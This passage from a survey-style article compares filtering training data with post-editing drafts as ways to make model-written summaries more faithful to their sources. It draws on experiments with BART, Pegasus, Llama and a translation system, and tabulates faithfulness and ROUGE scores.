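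ROUGE-1 depends on more than the choice of content, but unsupported entities in the references don't explain the gap. When the group deleted them, BottomUp's rewritten summaries scored 31.62 and UniLM's drafts scored 40.74. Clumsy wording probably explains little of the gap either, because the reviser is a BART model. BART scores 45.20 when it summarizes the articles from scratch, almost 14 points more than the reviser scores with BottomUp's drafts. The two models were trained differently, but the most likely reason for such a large gap is that the reviser keeps much of the draft's content.

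Weak drafts also need more than deletion. CompEdit raised the share of supported links in UniLM's drafts from 83% to 89%, close to the reviser's 90%. On BottomUp's drafts, CompEdit reached only 54%, compared with 85% for the reviser. Deleting unsupported names by rule gave BottomUp's summaries an entity precision of 91%, but the source still supported only 49% of their links. Most errors in these drafts were in how they combined words, and removing names did not correct them.

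### An editor that ignores the draft

An editor that can read the source could discard the draft and write a new summary, so in principle a bad draft sets no limit on the result. The ceilings from Hu's experiment therefore apply only to editors that can only replace and prune.

If an editor ignores the draft and a share g of its own summaries are faithful, it turns unfaithful drafts into faithful summaries at the rate c = g and faithful drafts into unfaithful ones at the rate h = 1 − g. The factor 1 − h − c in the formula is then zero, so the faithful share after editing is g regardless of the drafts. The break-even point is also g, so such an editor helps only if it is a more faithful summarizer than the one it corrects. In that case, it could have written the summary without a draft.

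Revisions range from small corrections to entirely new summaries, and language models often change more than a few faulty words. When DeepSeek-V3 refined literary translations in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, it changed between 21% and 25% of the words. A reviser that rewrites this much can repair a badly planned draft, but it can also introduce a new error in every sentence it rewrites.

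Gao's group warns that automatic scores don't show whether an editor corrected the draft or wrote a new summary. They trained some editors to produce the dataset's reference summary instead of a student's correction of the draft. In most cases these editors got the best automatic faithfulness scores, but they made few of the students' changes. For BART on the SAMSum chats, an editor trained on artificial swaps and then on reference summaries scored 2.3 for agreement with the students' edits, compared with 13.0 for one trained on the swaps and then on human corrections.

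Readers who only want a faithful summary may not care whether it resembles the draft. The resemblance matters more if a person has already approved the draft, or if the draft contains good choices that the editor would not have made. A test of an editor that can rewrite freely should also include summaries that the same model writes from the source alone. Without them, the test can't show whether the draft helped, hurt or made no difference.

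### People who edited poor drafts

People can also ignore a bad draft, but they don't always. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) had 72 people with experience in writing, journalism or communication summarize ten texts each. Half worked on XSum articles and half on Reddit posts. Within each half, one group wrote from scratch, another edited summaries by the Pegasus model, and another edited the dataset's reference summaries. The editors did not know where their drafts came from. Other people then rated the quality of the summaries.

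On Reddit, editing improved the drafts, but the edited summaries were still worse than those written from scratch. Raters scored the reference summaries, which the posters had written themselves, below Pegasus's summaries, and editing the references took longer than writing a new summary. On XSum, summary quality did not differ significantly between the three groups.

Lai and colleagues conclude that editing is less useful when the drafts are poor, particularly when inaccurate or incoherent. The Reddit results support this, but the XSum results are less clear. On XSum, raters scored Pegasus's drafts below the references, yet people who edited those drafts did about as well as people who wrote from scratch, and tended to finish sooner. Half of the XSum participants mentioned lacking background knowledge of the British news, compared with 8% on Reddit, so even a flawed draft may have given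 them a useful start. Each group had only 12 people, and the ratings covered overall quality, of which accuracy was just one part.

Participants did not consistently make more changes to worse drafts. Some rewrote good drafts to suit their own style, while others changed little in bad ones. One person who edited XSum references reported relying on the information in the draft and tending to "edit a few things, but not add anything major". Another read the article and wrote a summary before looking at the draft.

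## What happens when both remedies are tried on the same summarizer

Most studies compare one remedy with doing nothing. Comparing a filtered model from one study with an editor from another is unreliable, because the summarizers, test articles and scores all differ. A few groups have applied both remedies to the same summarizer.

### BART with clean training pairs or with an editor

Fabbri and colleagues trained one BART model on all of XSum and another on only the quarter of pairs whose reference summaries name nothing missing from the source. They then ran CompEdit, their compression editor, on the first model's summaries.

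| XSum summaries | Entity precision (%) | Supported links (%) | QAFactEval | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-1, unsupported entities deleted from references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all pairs | 61.59 | 82.80 | 1.960 | 45.20 | 43.59 |
| BART, clean pairs only | 80.42 | 89.53 | 2.161 | 41.10 | 41.32 |
| BART, all pairs, then CompEdit | 80.02 | 88.35 | 2.124 | 43.45 | 43.61 |
| BART, all pairs, then the reviser and CompEdit | 85.07 | 90.61 | 2.224 | 42.32 | 42.67 |

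Filtering and CompEdit gave almost the same entity precision, and filtering did slightly better on the two other faithfulness scores. But filtering lowered ROUGE-1 by 4.1 points, while CompEdit lowered it by less than 2.

The last column removes the penalty for leaving out unsupported names. CompEdit's loss disappears there, but the filtered model is still 2.3 points behind, so more than half of the drop from filtering has a cause other than unsupported names in the references. The filtered model probably chose worse content or worded it less like a journalist would.

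Running the reviser and then CompEdit beat filtering in every column of the table. The program picks the reviser's output by entity precision, so that column overstates the reviser's performance, but the other columns don't have this problem.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to filtering. The edited summaries come from a summarizer trained on all 204,000 pairs and an editor trained on the clean quarter, while the filtered model was trained only on the clean quarter. A fairer comparison would use a summarizer trained on all the pairs first and then on the clean ones, like the one Choubey and colleagues trained. The result is stronger evidence against discarding three quarters of a dataset than against cleaning data in general.

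In the group's human evaluation, the reviser and CompEdit cut the number of unfaithful CNN/DailyMail summaries from 62 to 30, while the entity-retrieval editor by Lee, Park and colleagues left 57. The evaluation did not include filtering, because the drafts came from existing systems and a model trained on filtered data would have had to write new ones. The results therefore show that editing can work, but not whether it works better than filtering.

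### Why a remedy's own score doesn't count

Both remedies usually rely on a detector, and researchers often grade the results with the same one, which can be misleading. Hu and colleagues had BART write several summaries of each XSum article and kept the one with the highest FactCC score, a method called reranking. The average FactCC score rose from 22.7 to 34.8, but the dependency-arc score rose only from 66.2 to 66.4, and SummaC from 24.5 to 24.7.

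Chance alone can produce a gain like the one on FactCC. Suppose ten summaries of an article are equally faithful, and the detector's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 12 points too high, so picking that summary raises the score by about 12 points without making the summary more faithful. A second detector with unrelated errors would show no gain.

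The same thing happens in training, where it is harder to see. A filter keeps the references that its detector overrates along with the good ones, and the summarizer learns to write more summaries like both. An editor trained on pairs chosen by a detector has the same problem. Chaudhury and colleagues therefore disregard these scores when they rank their methods.

### Pegasus with three different detectors

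Chaudhury and colleagues used each of three detectors twice, once to filter Pegasus's training data and once to choose training pairs for an editor of Pegasus's drafts. In the table, CTC measures how well a summary's content matches the source. They used neither CTC nor FactGraph to build these models.

| Detector | Remedy | FactGraph | CTC | ANLI | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 19.3 | 78.6 | 75.9 | 44.1 |
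| ANLI | Filtering | 18.6 | 79.4 | 69.3 | 43.6 |
| ANLI | Editing | 22.1 | 79.0 | 67.3 | 44.3 |
| FactCC | Filtering | 24.0 | 80.7 | 66.7 | 42.0 |
| FactCC | Editing | 22.6 | 78.8 | 66.5 | 44.4 |
| SummaC | Filtering | 30.6 | 81.6 | 69.7 | 38.1 |
| SummaC | Editing | 25.1 | 79.3 | 71.3 | 43.8 |

On FactGraph, editing scores higher than filtering with ANLI as the detector, but filtering scores slightly higher with FactCC and clearly higher with SummaC. Filtering seems to depend more on the detector, since its FactGraph scores range over 12 points, compared with 3 for editing. This is plausible because the filtered summarizer learns the task only from the pairs the detector keeps, while the editor starts from a draft by a fully trained model.

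Editing hardly changed ROUGE-1. Filtering with SummaC, which produced the most faithful summaries as measured by FactGraph and CTC, lowered it by 6 points. Chaudhury and colleagues didn't compute ROUGE against references without the unsupported entities, so it's unclear how much of that drop comes from lost content.

FactGraph agrees with human labels more closely than any other score in the study, but its developers trained it on human-labeled summaries from the same collection as the test articles. It may agree less closely on new summaries, and nobody rated these models' outputs by hand.

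The filtered models, like the editors, score below plain Pegasus on ANLI, which is the strangest result in the table. Both also score below it on the study's question-answering metric. Either both remedies made some aspect of faithfulness worse, or something else about these models did.

The study's reranking results point to the second explanation. When the group picked among ten summaries by the original Pegasus, the ANLI score stayed at 75.5 or above, whichever detector the group used. Filtering and editing both use a Pegasus model that the group fine-tuned itself, so the drop may come from how the group fine-tuned its models. Fine-tuning another Pegasus in the same way on unfiltered data would have tested this.

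### Using the noisy pairs instead of an editor

CaPE adds what a model learns from clean pairs and subtracts what it learns from noisy ones. It keeps all the data and needs no second model after training. Choubey and colleagues compared it with editors that replace names in the drafts of the same BART summarizer. The table shows the version of CaPE that selects data only by entity precision, because that version doesn't use the dependency-arc score to select data, which makes the score an independent measure.

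| Method | XSum, summaries with no unsupported link (%) | XSum, entity recall (%) | XSum, ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail, summaries with no unsupported link (%) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 34.8 | 53.7 | 45.3 | 75.0 | 1× |
| Filling blanks, editor trained on all pairs | 33.7 | 53.9 | 45.3 | 74.7 | 2× |
| Filling blanks, editor trained on clean pairs | 40.1 | 45.7 | 43.8 | 74.8 | 2× |
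| Swapping and ranking | 36.0 | 52.2 | 45.0 | 72.6 | 2× |
| CaPE, selection by entity precision | 39.1 | 53.4 | 45.2 | 80.5 | 1× |

On XSum, CaPE was about as faithful as the best editor and kept nearly all of BART's entity recall, while that editor lost 8 points of recall. On CNN/DailyMail, CaPE was the only method in the table that helped. It added only 8% to BART's training time, compared with 50% for the blank-filling editor on clean XSum pairs.

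The version of CaPE that uses both detectors for selection also did better on QAFactEval, a metric that neither selection step uses. It scored 2.205 on XSum, compared with 2.104 for BART and 2.098 for the best editor. The differences are modest, and human judges could hardly tell CaPE's summaries from BART's.

None of these editors can delete a phrase or rewrite a sentence. CompEdit, which can delete, came a year later from some of the same researchers, who did not test it against CaPE. The two can be compared roughly because both started from a BART model on XSum. CaPE at its strong setting and CompEdit each lowered ROUGE-1 by about 1.8 points. CompEdit raised entity precision by 18 points and CaPE by 10.5, but CompEdit lowered entity recall by 10.5 points and CaPE by only 1.3. The recall figures are somewhat unfair to CompEdit, since recall falls when an editor correctly deletes an unsupported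 entity that happens to match the reference summary.

### CNN/DailyMail leaves little to fix

On CNN/DailyMail, BART's entity precision was already 98.5% in the experiment by Fabbri and colleagues.

| CNN/DailyMail summaries | Entity precision (%) | QAFactEval | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 98.50 | 4.550 | 44.05 |
| BART, clean pairs only | 97.60 | 4.405 | 44.09 |
| BART, then CompEdit | 99.10 | 4.554 | 44.02 |
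| BART, then the reviser and CompEdit | 98.95 | 4.555 | 43.96 |

The editors brought almost no gain, although CompEdit changed 28% of the drafts and the two editors together changed 45%. Most of those edits must have either been harmless rewording or introduced about as many mistakes as they fixed.

Filtering made BART less faithful. The group suggests that this happened because the filter left a smaller training set, about 160,000 of 287,000 pairs. The drop may also have another cause, because the unfiltered model was a public BART summarizer that the group downloaded, and the two models may differ in more than their training data.

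A control in the CaPE study makes this more plausible. Choubey and colleagues fine-tuned the public model further on two random subsets of CNN/DailyMail and averaged the results with the original. The share of summaries with no unsupported link fell from 75.0% to 67.4%. Fine-tuning on pairs with high entity precision gave 68.2%. Further training seems to have hurt this model whether or not the data was clean, and a filter that checks only names made little difference on a dataset where nearly all the names are supported.

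### Whether the gains add up

Nothing prevents a developer from filtering the training data and then editing the drafts. Chaudhury and colleagues tried this with Pegasus.

| Training data | Editor | FactGraph | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | None | 19.3 | 38.0 |
| All pairs | SummaC | 25.1 | 37.6 |
| Filtered with FactCC | None | 24.0 | 35.1 |
| Filtered with FactCC | SummaC | 28.8 | 35.6 |
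| Filtered with SummaC | None | 30.6 | 31.2 |

The filter alone added 4.7 points on FactGraph, and one editor alone added 5.8. Together they added 9.5 points, or 90% of the sum of their separate gains. With each of the other two editors, the combined gain was at least as large a share of the sum. The gains were nearly additive even though the editors had been trained on the mistakes of the Pegasus model trained on unfiltered data.

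When most drafts are unfaithful, the gains from filtering and editing should nearly add up. If we treat the FactGraph score as the share of faithful summaries and assume the editor never spoils a good one, the editor fixes 5.8 of every 80.7 unfaithful drafts from the unfiltered model, or 7.2%. At the same rate, it would fix 5.5 of the 76 unfaithful drafts per hundred that remain after filtering. That would bring the score to 29.5, close to the actual 28.8. If the summarizer were already faithful nine times out of ten, filtering would remove much of what the editor could fix, and the gains would overlap more.

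No tested combination of filtering and post-editing scored higher on FactGraph than filtering with SummaC alone, but the SummaC-filtered model's ROUGE-L was more than 4 points lower. The group didn't try combining the SummaC filter with an editor, which might have produced the most faithful summaries.

Hu and colleagues combined their pruning editor with masking, the training method that ignores unsupported words in the references. Their summarizer was much weaker than BART. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

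| XSum summaries | ClozE | FactCC | Dependency-arc | SummaC | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 55.1 | 20.0 | 59.1 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| Masking | 56.0 | 21.7 | 58.3 | 23.3 | 26.5 |
| Pruning | 59.2 | 25.9 | 63.9 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| Both | 60.6 | 27.8 | 63.7 | 24.4 | 26.0 |

Combining pruning and masking scored best on ClozE and FactCC, while pruning alone was marginally better on the other two faithfulness scores. Pruning looks much more effective than masking here, but its editor accepts a cut only if all four scores improve. Because the same scores are used to choose the cuts and to evaluate them, the table doesn't show which remedy is better.

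A fifth score, QUALS, which is based on question answering, is also part of the editor's test. It was best with masking alone, at −1.29, and fell to −1.37 after pruning. That shouldn't be possible if the editor rejects every cut that lowers a score, so either the score varies from run to run or the table contains a mistake.

The group also ran the editor after FactPEGASUS, a summarizer by Wan and Bansal that combines special pretraining with corrected references. Its summaries scored 83.6 on the dependency-arc measure, compared with 63.8 for ordinary Pegasus, and pruning raised the score to 85.8. But ROUGE-1 was 14.3, compared with 43.1 for Pegasus, and only about 2% of word pairs matched the references. This low overlap probably means that the summaries missed the point of the article or that something went wrong when the group reproduced the model, and pruning can't fix either problem.

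### Fine-tuning and editing with language models

The closest comparison on a recent language model is the clinical study by Seethakantha and colleagues, in which clinicians counted errors in patient instructions. It compares training with editing on Llama 3.1 8B but doesn't include filtering.

| System | Errors | Consistency (1–5) | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 36 | 3.55 | 4.73 |
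| Llama, prompted | 29 | 4.08 | 4.05 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on doctors' references | 57 | 3.03 | 4.53 |
| Llama, each draft revised with a detector | 22 | 4.13 | 4.53 |
| Llama, preference training on drafts and revisions | 15 | 4.40 | 4.05 |

Fine-tuning on the doctors' own instructions made Llama more fluent, but unsupported procedures alone rose from 2 to 11.

Preference training's lead over editing is less certain than it appears in the table. If errors occur independently, two equally good systems would show a gap at least as large as the one between 22 and 15 about a quarter of the time. The table also shows the best version of each method, and those versions used different detectors. Preference training cut errors from 26 to 13 in a smaller Llama model, but only from 15 to 13 in a Gemma model. Only one clinician counted the errors for these two models.

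Cleaning the references before training would have been a fairer test of training. Hegselmann and colleagues cleaned them for the same task with Llama 2 70B and cut hallucinations by 40%. The same reduction here would cut the 57 errors to about 34, still more than the prompted model made. That is only a guess, because the models differ.

Filtering looks more attractive when a language model writes the training summaries. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check XSum summaries and found unfaithful passages in 70% of those by Llama 3.2 1B but only 25% of those by Llama 3.1 8B. A filter would keep three quarters of the larger model's summaries, whereas annotators found hallucinated words in about three quarters of XSum's human-written references. The group objects to editing because it adds delay and computing costs, but did not run an editor to measure how much it would improve the summaries.

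Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, filter preference pairs instead of reference summaries. A summarizer writes two similar summaries of each document, and the pair enters the training set only if SummaC and a similarity score agree on which is more faithful. Ye et al. evaluate the trained models with different metrics, AlignScore and FactCC, to avoid judging the remedy by the scores used for filtering. They report gains for models from BART to Llama 3.2 but do not include a post-editor in the comparison.

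Their measurements before training also show how much the drafts have changed. On XSum with beam search, which tracks several likely versions of a summary and returns the most probable, BART scored 61.9 on AlignScore and Llama 3.2 3B scored 86.1. When the models instead drew each word at random according to its probability, BART fell to 19.2 and Llama to 67.3. Switching BART from beam search to random sampling changed its score more than replacing it with Llama under beam search did, so any comparison of remedies has to keep the method of choosing words fixed.

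People who only prompt a model can also try to prevent errors or correct them afterward. Liu and colleagues tested both approaches in 2026 with five leading language models. With an ordinary prompt, human-written summaries beat the models' on faithfulness in 68% of comparisons. This fell to 65% when each model listed the source's claims before writing, and to 64% when it revised its own draft. Revision was therefore almost no better than listing the claims first. It also made the summaries less competitive on coherence and conciseness, and the group suspects that the models tended to drop content they were unsure about.

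### Editing before and after training in a translation system

*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the AI company Cohere that uses an editor at both stages. The system translates rather than summarizes, so its editor can't fix a doubtful detail by leaving it out, as CompEdit does.

To make training data, the model translates a text, a second model marks the errors, and a third corrects them. The second and third models repeat these steps until no major error remains or ten rounds have passed. The draft and the corrected version then become a preference pair. If the draft has no errors, the program discards the text because the model has nothing to learn from it. Filtering a summarization dataset instead removes the flawed examples.

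The training stage built mainly on these pairs raised the quality score from 76.2 to 80.1, and the group credits the pairs with its largest improvements. The group also trains the model to edit, and filters the data for this training by keeping a draft and its correction only if a judge model scores the correction higher.

After training, users can have the model mark and correct errors in its own translations. On a newer test set, this raised the quality score from 83.6 to 84.4. It slightly lowered the scores for following a glossary (from 89.7 to 87.9), for long documents (from 48.9 to 47.8) and for preserving the structure of formatted files (from 93.7 to 93.3).

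Editing the training data thus seems to have helped more than editing the finished model's output, but the two gains were measured on different test sets. Separate models corrected the training data, whereas the finished model corrected its own output, which had less left to fix. In both cases, the quality scores came from a language model much like the judges that had selected the training data. On xCOMET, a translation score from a smaller model trained on human ratings, self-editing raised the result only from 80.6 to 80.7, on an older and easier test set.
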